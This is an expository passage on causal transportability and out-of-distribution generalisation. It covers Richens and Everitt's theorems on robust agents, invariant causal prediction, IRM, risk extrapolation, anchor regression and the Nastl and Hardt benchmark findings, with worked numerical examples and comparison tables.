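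The theory also covers the effects of treatments. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in mild cases and 30 in severe ones. A trial in which 80% of patients are mild cases finds an average gain of 14 points. At a hospital where 70% of cases are severe, the expected average gain is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points. This calculation averages over severity as the slimming-pill one averaged over exercise, but it uses the new hospital's mix of cases. It is valid only if S does not also point at recovery, as it might if the new hospital had fewer nurses.

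### Bounds when there is no exact answer

The training data and the causal diagram together often do not determine a model's error in the new environment. More data from the old environments cannot fix this, but it may still be possible to put an upper limit on the error. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, call the problem of finding such limits partial transportability.

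A simple case is a diagnostic model that errs on 5% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones. If only the mix of severity can change, its error rate at any new hospital must lie between 5% and 30%. If the analyst knows that at least half of the new cases are severe, the range narrows to between 17.5% and 30%. If the disease mechanism may change in any way, the range is 0 to 100%, which is useless. For the effects of interventions, *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) applies the term only when the range is narrower than 0 to 100%.

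For harder cases, Jalaldoust and colleagues search through all the causal models that fit both the data and the diagram for the one in which the classifier does worst. The search is manageable when variables have few values. If X and Y are both binary and X affects Y, Y can respond in only four ways. It is always 0, always 1, the same as X or the opposite of X. However complicated the mechanism is, the search only has to cover the probabilities of these responses and how they are associated with X. For larger problems, they train neural networks constrained by the diagram. They also give a procedure for finding the classifier with the lowest worst-case error.

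One of their examples shows why low error in several environments is weak evidence by itself. Ten binary causes and some hidden noise determine a label. An input W records the noise, with an error rate of 1% in one training environment, 2% in the other and 50% in the new environment. Another input, Z, is an effect of the label. In every environment it copies the label 90% of the time and W the rest of the time. The table shows the error rates of three classifiers.

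| Inputs used | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The training columns contain no evidence that the first classifier will fail and the third will not. But an analyst who knows that the mechanism of W may change, and that the mechanism of Z will not, has reason to distrust the first. The classifier that uses only causes is stable, but its error in the new environment is five times that of the classifier that uses only an effect.

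### What a robust agent must have learned

Transportability theory shows what an analyst can do with causal knowledge, but not that a trained model needs it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, note that the theory assumes everything the analyst knows takes the form of a causal graph. Neural networks have many other built-in tendencies, which might be good enough. The hierarchy theorem does not establish that a model needs causal knowledge either, because good decisions may not require answers to every causal question. Richens and Everitt set out to prove that causal knowledge is necessary without assuming it.

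"Robust agents learn causal world models" considers an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a pay-off. The agent could be a classifier whose decision is the predicted label. Its regret is the difference between its expected pay-off and that of the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing a decision based on the observed variables. The agent must cope with local interventions and random mixtures of them, and it is told which intervention has taken place. A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing the value, shifting it by a constant, or swapping 0 and 1.

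Theorem 1 concerns an agent that chooses optimally under every such mixture. For almost all decision tasks that meet the assumptions below, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the pay-off, including those the agent never observes.

A small example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* shows how the proof works. An agent guesses whether a hidden variable A is 0 or 1, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A is 0 with probability 0.7 when another variable, B, is 0, and with probability 0.1 when B is 1. An observer who does not know these probabilities can find them by watching the agent's guesses. The observer tells the agent that B will be set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be set to 1. The probability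 that A is 0 is then 0.7q. As q increases, an optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this probability reaches 1/2, at q = 5/7, so the observer can calculate the unknown probability as (1/2)/(5/7) = 0.7. A similar test with B set to 1 gives 0.1. Because the two results differ, B must affect A. If A affected B instead, both tests would give the same probability.

Theorem 2 shows that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies still determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ. With δ = 0.05 in the example, the agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate of 0.7 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. At δ = 0.1 the range is roughly twice as wide. If B changed the probability of A by only one or two points, errors of this size would hide the link, so the method may miss weak causal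 links, but it never adds false ones. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, Richens and Everitt identified the right causal graph about 90% of the time even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in pay-off between the two decisions.

Theorem 3 proves the converse. A complete causal model is enough to work out an optimal policy after any of these shifts, for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model. An approximate model is enough for low regret, which grows in proportion to the model's errors. Together, the theorems show that low regret across all these shifts is equivalent to having an approximately correct causal model.

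Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so the old links between symptoms and risk no longer hold. To judge patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system would need this knowledge to do the same.

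The theorems also imply that no training method can always produce low-regret policies for the new environments unless its training data contain enough information to identify the causal graph. In the blood example, data on X and Y from a single environment do not contain enough information, so without further assumptions no method can reliably produce a model that has low regret under every shift in X or Y.

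### What the theorems assume

The result assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the pay-off. This holds for ordinary classification but not for most robots, or for a bank whose refusal of a loan changes the applicant's finances. The result also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, because otherwise the agent could ignore every shift. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced tasks. For example, if a variable changes only how widely the pay-off varies, not its average, an agent that maximises the average can ignore that variable.

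The strongest assumption is that the agent does well after any local intervention on any variable in the environment, including hidden ones. But the theorems do not require it to handle every kind of change. For example, changes in how cases are selected do not fit naturally into this framework.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents must detect a change through their senses, while the agents in the theorems receive a description of it. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing the shift only makes the task easier, so any knowledge required in the easier case is also required in the harder one. That answer works for their claim that causal knowledge is necessary, but the proof that it is sufficient also depends on knowing the shift, and a hospital may not know that its supplier has changed the blood test. *Planning under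 Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) deals with this by having the agent track how likely it is to be in each possible environment as well as in each state.

### Agents that act over many steps

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. The workshop version gives the example of an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on wets the grass, and the system is rewarded partly for wet grass. In that version, recovering the causal model in such cases requires optimal policies and some prior knowledge, including what the decision directly affects and how.

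For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan apply the same method to two consecutive steps and treat the earlier decision as one more variable. If the environment works the same way at every step, this reveals the causal links within each step and from one step to the next. If it doesn't, the result can be misleading. For example, on two days in the rainy season, an irrigation system seems to have no effect on soil moisture because the ground is already soaked.

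Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment that it can observe fully. Let P be the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal with up to n successive sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

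√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. By contrast, the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate goals may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

An agent can be competent at many goals in familiar conditions without having the causal knowledge it would need in new ones. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change together at each step. The probabilities of moving between states can be the same whether the first variable affects the second or the second affects the first. An agent could therefore plan perfectly for every goal without knowing which variable affects the other, then fail when somebody intervenes on one of them. Whether large models have learned such causal knowledge anyway is an empirical question.

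### Whether trust needs a guarantee

A model without a guarantee may still work. In the blood example, the rule 0.8X still holds under the new diet if the substance causes the disease, although nobody could have shown this from the data. Halley's table was useful even though he had no theory of mortality.

Defenders of the causal view can reply that trust needs a reason as well as a good outcome. Two hospitals could have identical records and identical models, with one hospital in each of the two possible worlds. After the diet changes, only one hospital's model would still work, and its owners could not have known from the records that it would be theirs. Halley did have a reason, since he assumed that annuity buyers would die at the same rates as people in Breslau. Jalaldoust and colleagues argue that statistical relationships stay stable across environments because the mechanisms behind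 them do. On this account, Halley's assumption was causal even though he drew no graph.

This reply is persuasive, but it makes the view a weaker claim. Halley needed only one assumption about which rates would stay the same, which is far less than a causal model of death. A hospital might need even less. Suppose it plans to use 0.8X only for patients with high levels of the substance, drawn from the same population as before. Selecting patients by X leaves P(Y|X) unchanged in both causal models, so the hospital does not need to know which is right. It needs to know only that the change it expects would have the same effect on P(Y|X) under every causal model it considers possible.

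The same point limits what we can conclude from the theorems of Richens and Everitt, because few models have to perform well under every possible intervention. Suppose the agent that guesses A will face only two changes, B set to 0 and B set to 1. If A is more likely to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the agent needs to know only that, not the exact probabilities. If the probabilities that A is 0 were 0.7 and 0.6, the agent could guess 0 both times without knowing that B affects A. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but less of it, and their theorems do not determine how much.

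Engineers do not always have to give a model its causal graph. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), a model without a graph did as well outside its training distribution as one with the correct graph when both had matched training data and could observe the whole environment. The graph helped when the models could observe only part of the environment, and when the environment's layout changed. These findings are compatible with the theorems, since a model might learn the causal structure from sufficiently varied data.

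Finding a causal model in an agent's behaviour would not by itself justify trust. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* includes the objection that recovering a causal model from an agent's choices does not show that the agent uses one internally. A more practical problem is that the recovery method works only if the agent is already robust to the full range of shifts, which is what somebody deciding whether to deploy it wants to find out. Theorem 3 shows that a correct causal model contains enough information to compute good decisions, but a trained network might contain that information and still fail to use it.

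### The assumptions in a diagram

Causal diagrams can also rest on unsupported assumptions. Each missing arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another, and the blood example shows that data may be unable to confirm even the direction of an arrow. In a selection diagram, a missing arrow from S is a claim about an environment from which there may be no data yet. If the analyst forgets that the new hospital has fewer nurses, the calculation will still give a gain of exactly 24 points.

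The best reply is that every forecast for a new environment relies on assumptions of this kind, and a diagram at least makes them visible. A nurse can point out that it omits the effect of staffing on recovery. The analyst can then add that arrow and check whether the forecast still holds, becomes a range or fails. Experiments can also test some arrows directly. None of this helps if everyone overlooks the same difference.

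Some statisticians prefer to avoid diagrams. *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012), a blog post responding to a question from Bareinboim, favours multilevel models for carrying results between settings. Such a model estimates how much an effect varies between hospitals and uses that variation to set the uncertainty for the next one. If a drug's benefit averages 14 points across many hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5, the forecast for a new hospital would be roughly 4 to 24 points. The analyst need not say which mechanisms differ, but must assume that the new hospital resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble each other. That assumption may be reasonable for another hospital in the same country, but it is much harder to defend for a treatment policy that none of the old hospitals has tried.

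## The view that a model should use only causes or stable relationships

Engineers who cannot draw a reliable causal diagram may still have data from several hospitals or periods. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed using the differences between such environments to find reliable inputs for a model. If nothing interferes with the mechanism that produces an outcome, the outcome's direct causes predict it in the same way in every environment, whatever happens to the other variables. A model that uses only these causes should then keep working. Other researchers have relaxed this restriction to allow any inputs with a stable relationship to the outcome, causal or not.

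### Why causes give the best worst case

Suppose that exposure to a toxin, C, makes people ill, and that the illness raises the level of a blood marker, Z. Severity is Y = C + N and the marker is Z = Y + M, where C, N and M are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If a model predicts severity as (1 − b)C + bZ, its error is (1 − b)N − bM, with mean square (1 − b)² + b². Ordinary training gives b = 1/2 and a mean squared error of 0.5. Ignoring the marker (b = 0) gives a mean squared error of 1.

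If a hospital switches to a cheaper blood test that adds independent noise of variance V to the marker, the error becomes (1 − b)² + b²(1 + V). For b = 1/2 this is 0.5 + V/4, which is worse than ignoring the marker once V exceeds 2. For any non-zero b, the error grows without limit as V increases. The rule that uses only the cause has an error of 1 whatever V is, so it has the lowest worst-case error if V has no limit.

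Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a general version. Let S be a set of inputs for which P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment. The best prediction from X_S alone then achieves the lowest possible value of

the maximum over P of E_P[(Y − f(X))²],

where P ranges over all distributions that keep P(Y | X_S) fixed. To see why, take any such distribution and imagine a twin in which X_S and Y behave exactly as before but the other inputs are pure noise. In the twin, no rule can beat the best prediction from X_S, and that prediction has the same error in both. Every other rule must therefore have a worst case at least as bad.

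Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compared average errors. Suppose the marker rises by γ for each unit of severity, and γ varies between hospitals. If γ averages zero, ignoring the marker works at least as well, on average over new hospitals, as using a rule learned from pooled data. If the average is not zero, as would be the case for a useful marker, the result holds only if γ varies a lot.

### What the argument assumes

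Somebody must have recorded all of the outcome's parents. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain what happens otherwise. If C is a recorded parent and U an unrecorded one, then in environment e

P_e(Y | C) = the sum over u of P(Y | C, U = u) × P_e(U = u | C).

A cause's effect can depend on another variable whose distribution changes between settings, even if the mechanism stays fixed. Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients who have a certain gene and 20% of the others. If half of the treated patients at one hospital have the gene and 90% do at another, the cure rates are 50% and 74%, even though the drug works in the same way at both. A model trained at the first hospital using only the recorded cause, the drug, would predict the wrong cure rate at the second. Hidden confounders create the same problem.

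The outcome's mechanism must also stay the same in the new environment. Training data cannot confirm this, just as they cannot confirm the absence of an arrow in a selection diagram. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues accept this limitation and doubt that anyone can prove much about new environments without such an assumption.

The worst-case result holds only if shifts can be of any size. If the hospital knows that V will be at most B, the best weight on the marker is b = 1/(2 + B), and the worst-case error is (1 + B)/(2 + B), which is below 1 for every finite B. With B = 2, for example, the best weight is 1/4 and the error never exceeds 0.75. A rule that ignores effects is therefore too cautious whenever there is a known limit, and in practice most blood tests do not get arbitrarily bad.

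### Searching for stable inputs

Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, looks for the parents by testing every subset S of the inputs. The hypothesis for each subset is that

Y = X_S β + ε, with the same β and the same distribution of ε in every environment.

A quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The method then reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

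If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the probability that every reported input is a true parent is at least 95%. This is because the true set of parents passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, any input that appears in every passing subset must belong to it.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use similar tests, but their aim is good prediction, so they choose the subset with the lowest error among those that pass. The table shows the results of both methods on the toxin example, with unlimited data from two environments. In the first environment, C, N and M all have variance 1.

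| What differs in the second environment | Subsets that pass | Peters and colleagues report | Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four, including the empty set | No inputs | C and Z |
| M has variance 2 | The empty set; C | No inputs | C |
| C has variance 4 | C; C and Z | C | C and Z |
| Both changes | C | C | C |

Invariant causal prediction identifies no causes when the environments are identical, which avoids a false claim but doesn't help with prediction. The second method keeps the marker when only the spread of exposure differs, because nothing has yet disturbed the marker. Keeping it halves the error, but the method offers no protection if the blood test changes later.

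Neither method requires the analyst to know what differs between the environments. Peters and colleagues even allow the analyst to create environments by splitting one dataset, as long as the outcome cannot affect the variable used for the split. The main practical limit is the number of input subsets to search, which doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs. The search also makes little sense for photographs, because individual pixels are not causes.

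### Learning stable features

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has the network learn its own features instead of choosing among recorded inputs. One part of the network turns an input into features, and a classifier uses those features to make a prediction. IRM minimises the sum of the average losses in the training environments, subject to the condition that the same classifier is the best possible one for those features in every training environment.

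This condition is hard to enforce directly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore proposes a simpler version, in which Φ produces the prediction itself and w is a single number that multiplies it:

minimise the sum over e of R^e(Φ) + λ × (the slope of R^e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

A slope of zero means that scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. In the pair of toxin environments where both variances change, the rule (C + Z)/2 has a slope of 0 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second, so IRM penalises it. The rule that uses only C has a slope of 0 in both.

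The rule 0.26C + 0.60Z does too. Its errors are 0.54 and 0.96, which average 0.75, while C alone has an error of 1 in both. IRM therefore selects the rule that relies on the marker, however large λ is. If the variance of M later rose to 10 and that of C returned to 1, this rule's error would be about 3.8. Invariant causal prediction gets the right answer from the same data because it compares all the coefficients and the size of the errors, whereas IRM's penalty tests only whether one overall multiplier is right. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) identifies this gap between the full condition and its simplified version as a cause of failure even with unlimited data.

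Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues introduced, has a different penalty:

minimise the sum over e of R^e + β × the variance of R^e across environments

The method is based on the idea that differences between training environments may indicate larger differences to come, so a model with equal losses in all of them should be safer. In the two toxin environments, the rule based on C alone is the only linear rule with equal errors, so the method converges to it as β grows. But equal errors are the wrong target if some environments are inherently harder to predict. If N had variance 1 at one hospital and 2 at another, the rule based on C would have errors of 1 and 2, and the penalty would push the model away from it.

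### Protection against shifts of limited size

Anchor regression, due to Rothenhäusler and colleagues, lets the analyst choose how much protection to buy. It uses an anchor, A, a variable from outside the system that shifts the others, such as the laboratory that processed a sample. The method splits each prediction error into the part that a linear regression on A can explain and the rest, then minimises

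E[(the rest)²] + γ × E[(the part explained by A)²]

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. As γ grows, the method approaches a rule whose errors are unrelated to the anchor. For values in between, it minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor caused in training, with up to γ times their variance.

Suppose one laboratory's marker readings are 1 too high and another's are 1 too low, with equal numbers of patients at each. The best weight on the marker is then b = 1/(2 + γ). The table shows the mean squared error if the offsets stay at 1 or grow.

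| Rule | Weight on the marker | Offsets of ±1 | Offsets of ±3 | Offsets of ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 1/11 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Cause only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 9, the rule performs best of the three at an offset of 3, the size it was designed for, but the cause-only rule performs better at 10. The data cannot determine the right γ, because it depends on how large future shifts will be. The rule also protects only against shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables. If the patients had a second marker that both laboratories measured correctly, raising γ would shift weight onto that marker, which might itself later become unreliable.

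### How many environments are enough

All of these methods identify unstable relationships by how they change between environments, so they need environments that differ in the right ways. A third toxin environment, with M at variance 3 and C at 1, would rule out the bad rule that IRM produced above. The number of environments needed grows quickly with more inputs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that if there are no more training environments than unstable features, a rule built entirely on those features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training loss than the stable rule. It also shows that in nonlinear problems, IRM can fail badly unless the new environment resembles the training ones.

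Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, give a guarantee for IRM when the outcome is a polynomial function of hidden causes. The number of environments the guarantee requires grows like n^p, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. Ten inputs and a cubic relationship would require on the order of a thousand environments, and few hospital networks have that many hospitals. They also show that IRM has no clear advantage under covariate shift, where ordinary training approaches the same rule with about as much data.

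Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* They prove that a model that is optimal in every training environment will also be optimal in new ones if the training environments together cover every combination of causal and background features. For animal photographs, this means every kind of animal on every background. With few environments, nobody can verify this condition or its alternatives. Penalties that encourage invariance can also do harm, because they may remove causal information that the training environments did not require. Vuong and colleagues offer this as a reason such methods often fail to beat ordinary training.

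### Assuming the wrong invariance

IRM looks for features Φ such that P(Y | Φ) is the same in every environment. This condition is right for some causal structures but wrong under label shift, for example when a disease is more common at one clinic than at another but produces a symptom in the same way at both. IRM's condition then rules out the symptom, even though P(Φ | Y) is the same at both clinics.

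Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three causal structures, each of which requires a different distribution to be stable. If the outcome Y causes the inputs, P(Φ | Y) should be stable, where Φ is the learned features. If the inputs cause the outcome, P(Y | Φ) should be stable. If a hidden confounder affects the outcome and, by a separate route, some of the inputs, P(Φ) should be stable. Enforcing the wrong condition can remove information that the model needs. Their method measures how badly the learned features violate each condition and puts most of the penalty on the condition that fits best. On artificial data with 5,000 cases, it identified the right structure in at least 95% of runs.

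Colored MNIST consists of digit images whose colour matches the label in training but mostly contradicts it in the test. The label determines the colour, so Behnam and Wang class the dataset with the symptom example. In their experiment, ordinary training scored 27.2% on the test environment and IRM scored 21.3%. They attribute IRM's result to its enforcing the condition for the wrong structure. Their own method reached 45.2%, a clear improvement but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

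Their explanation for IRM's low score is doubtful. The two labels are about equally common in every Colored MNIST environment, unlike the disease at the two clinics. As a result, the chance of each label given the digit's shape and the chance of each shape given the label are both stable, so shape satisfies both conditions. Colour violates both, because its agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90%. A method that fully enforced either condition would have to ignore colour.

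The other results support the same conclusion. Behnam and Wang also tested CIRCE, a method that enforces the supposedly correct condition, and it did worst, at 10.3%. Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM did much better than ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST. IRM did less well in a variant where a hidden confounder linked colour and label, with an error of 45% against 70% for ordinary training. In Behnam and Wang's experiment, scores varied so much between the five runs (a standard deviation of 13 points for IRM and 11 for ordinary training) that the six-point gap may be chance. The simplest explanation is that the penalties were too weak, or the training too poor, to stop the networks using colour.

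### Representation transplants

Sometimes there may be no useful features with a stable relationship to the outcome. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, give the example of predicting how people answer moral questions. The answer depends on the question, x, and on the respondent's values, u, which nobody recorded. Any prediction then combines two steps:

P(y | x) = the sum over u of P(u | x) × P(y | x, u)

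Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call the first factor abduction, which is a guess about who is answering. The second, deduction, is what such a person would say. Suppose 90% of people who judge acts by their results would approve of a risky drug trial, and 20% of people who follow fixed rules would. A panel where 80% judge by results and the rest follow rules gives 76% approval, and a panel where 30% judge by results gives 41%. The relationship between question and answer differs between the panels, so a method that looks for a stable P(Y | Φ) may find nothing to use. But each kind of person answers the same way in both panels. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume only that the second factor, deduction, is stable.

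The training data do not reveal the two factors separately. An approval rate of 76% could also come from a panel where everyone approves with probability 0.76, and then a change of panel would make no difference. The method therefore searches over the splits of the trained model's predictions that fit the training data. For each split, it builds a possible new environment with a "transplant", a linear change to the part of the network's internal representation that carries information about who is answering. The transplant leaves unchanged the part that determines what they would say. One algorithm looks for the transplant that increases the classifier's error most, another retrains the classifier against all the transplants found so far, and the two alternate until the worst-case error stops changing.

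If the assumptions hold, data are unlimited and optimisation is perfect, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error over all the environments that the assumptions allow. The most important assumption, closure, is that every transplanted representation corresponds to an input that could occur in the other environment. Engineers can check this between training environments, but not for the new environment.

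The next table compares the methods' percentage accuracy on the Colored MNIST environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim took their figures for the older methods from DomainBed, a standard suite of tests for generalisation to new environments.

| Method | Behnam and Wang | Jalaldoust and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 10.0 |
| IRM | 21.3 | 10.2 |
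| Risk extrapolation | 24.3 | 10.2 |
| CIRCE | 10.3 | not tested |
| Behnam and Wang's method | 45.2 | not tested |
| Representation transplants | not tested | 76.0 |

Part of the difference between the columns probably comes from how the researchers chose settings such as the strength of the penalty. Behnam and Wang chose theirs by accuracy in the test environment, which nobody could do before deployment. The figures in the right-hand column come from settings chosen by accuracy in the training environments. That rule works against any method that succeeds, because a network that switched from colour to shape would drop from about 85% to 75% accuracy in training and so would not be selected. The paper that introduced IRM reported 66.9% for it on this test. IRM's score can range from 10% to 67% depending on the tuning, so it is hard to trust when there is no test environment to tune it on.

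The transplant method's 76.0% is therefore impressive, since it came under the stricter rule, and it is about what a model using shape alone would score. But the networks may not have been using shape alone. That would give an error of about 25% in every environment, whereas many saved versions had errors of 35–42% in the training environments and 22–30% in the reversed one. They seem to have learned to predict the opposite of the label that colour indicated in training, which raises accuracy when the correlation reverses and lowers it when it doesn't.

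The gains are smaller on real pictures, where nobody designed the shift to fit a method's assumptions. PACS is a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and the test is to recognise them in a style missing from training. The transplant method averaged 84.6% on PACS, against 85.5% for ordinary training. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that style changes more than the abduction step, since a silhouette that works as a sketch may look like something else in a photograph. On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, the method scored 69.3%, against 66.5% for ordinary training. Behnam and Wang also tested their three stability conditions on PACS, and whichever style they held out, the features learned from the other styles violated all three.

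## The view that a model should use every predictive feature

Some researchers would give a model every recorded feature that improves its predictions, whether the feature is a cause of the outcome, an effect of it or neither, because methods that search for stable features gain so little on real images. They accept that a model using only causes has the lowest worst-case error when shifts can be of any size, but they doubt that real shifts are often bad enough to justify the accuracy lost by leaving out other features.

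### Causes against all features

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the main evidence. It uses 16 classification tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes, is unemployed or votes, and which hospital patients die. The data are tables whose columns have ordinary meanings, like age or education, so Nastl and Hardt could look up existing research on what each column affects. Each dataset comes divided into environments, which for diabetes are groups of survey respondents of different races.

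The researchers called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. Their wider group of arguably causal features also includes those that the outcome may affect in return and those that plausibly affect the outcome. They called a feature anti-causal only if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the outcome.

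Four of the 25 features in the diabetes data are causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet, exercise and alcohol are among the 13 that are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis and insulin can make them gain weight. Six are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to buy.

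For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks. They chose the settings by in-distribution accuracy, then tested the models in an environment absent from the training data. Allowing for statistical error, the models with all features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, both in and out of distribution. Models with the arguably causal features likewise did better than those with only the strictly causal ones on every task. The differences were about a percentage point on diabetes and well over ten points on income. On seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

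On seven tasks, the models using all features also lost significantly less accuracy in new environments than the causal models did. This matters because a less accurate model might still be more dependable if its accuracy fell less in new environments. The causal model lost less only on hospital mortality, where it was again predicting the more common label.

The anti-causal features gave the most surprising result. In the five tasks that had them, these features alone never beat a constant guess in distribution, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Yet adding them to the causal features raised out-of-distribution accuracy on all five. A feature that doesn't improve on a constant guess by itself can still help when combined with others. Suppose 10% of people have a disease and a symptom triples the odds of it. The symptom raises the risk only to 25%, so the best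 yes-or-no guess is still "no" for everyone. But if other facts have already put somebody's risk at 40%, the symptom raises it to 67%, and the best guess becomes "yes".

Nastl and Hardt also ran methods designed for the problem, including IRM and risk extrapolation, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually found none, and invariant causal prediction found a cause on one task out of six. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

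Some features are probably labelled wrongly, so the researchers removed features from the causal group one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these feature sets did better than the full set. The exceptions all came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Dropping the column for the skill being tested improved out-of-distribution accuracy there, and nobody has explained why. The skill surely affects whether the student answers correctly, so the only feature that clearly reduced accuracy was one of the most obvious causes in the study.

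### Benchmarks and accuracy on the line

Similar results had already appeared for images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the test suite the transplant study took its comparison figures from. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods when all were tested under equal conditions on seven datasets.

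Ordinary test scores also turned out to be a good guide to performance elsewhere. Models that do better in distribution tend to do better out of distribution too, a pattern that Miller and colleagues named "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give the definition as

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy)| ≤ ε for every model,

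where ε is a small tolerance and Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If a = 2, a model that scores 97.7% in distribution scores about 84% in the new environment, and one that scores 84% scores about 69%. Both lose a lot of accuracy, but the better model stays better. An engineer could then choose between models by their ordinary test scores, which would have been the wrong way to choose between the networks trained on watermarked cats and dogs.

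### Why extra features can help

Nastl and Hardt suggest that the environments in their tables may be little more than reweightings of one another, which would be covariate shift. If so, a model close to the best rule in one environment is also close to the best rule in the others, regardless of which of its features are causes. Adding features can make covariate shift a better description of the data, as recording exercise does in the exercise population.

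Reddy and colleagues assume instead that P(Y|X) changes between environments, because hidden confounders have a different distribution in each. In their simulated data, the outcome rises with an input in every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes down, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. IRM, risk extrapolation and Group DRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group, also learned the wrong direction.

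Suppose a patient's recovery score is 20 + dose − 2 × severity, and nobody recorded severity. At the first hospital, severity is 2 and patients receive doses of 1 or 3, so they score 17 or 19. At the second, severity is 8 and the doses are 7 or 9, so patients score 11 or 13. A higher dose helps at both hospitals, but the line fitted to all four points slopes downward, at 19 − 0.8 × dose. At a third hospital, severity is 12 and the doses are 11 or 13, so patients score 7 or 9.

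| Rule | Prediction at dose 11 (true score 7) | Prediction at dose 13 (true score 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled line: 19 − 0.8 × dose | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| Correct dose effect, one baseline: 10 + dose | 21 | 23 |
| With the hospital's average dose: 20 + dose − 2 × average | 7 | 9 |

The second rule gets the causal effect of the dose exactly right but makes by far the worst predictions. The pooled line gets this effect wrong, but it gets the general level of the scores roughly right because high doses indicate severe cases. The third rule uses the hospital's average dose as a proxy for severity and makes no errors. Reddy and colleagues likewise recovered the correct direction by giving a model summary statistics for each environment. Adding a variable that the hidden confounder affected improved the predictions further, even though the variable neither caused nor resulted from the outcome.

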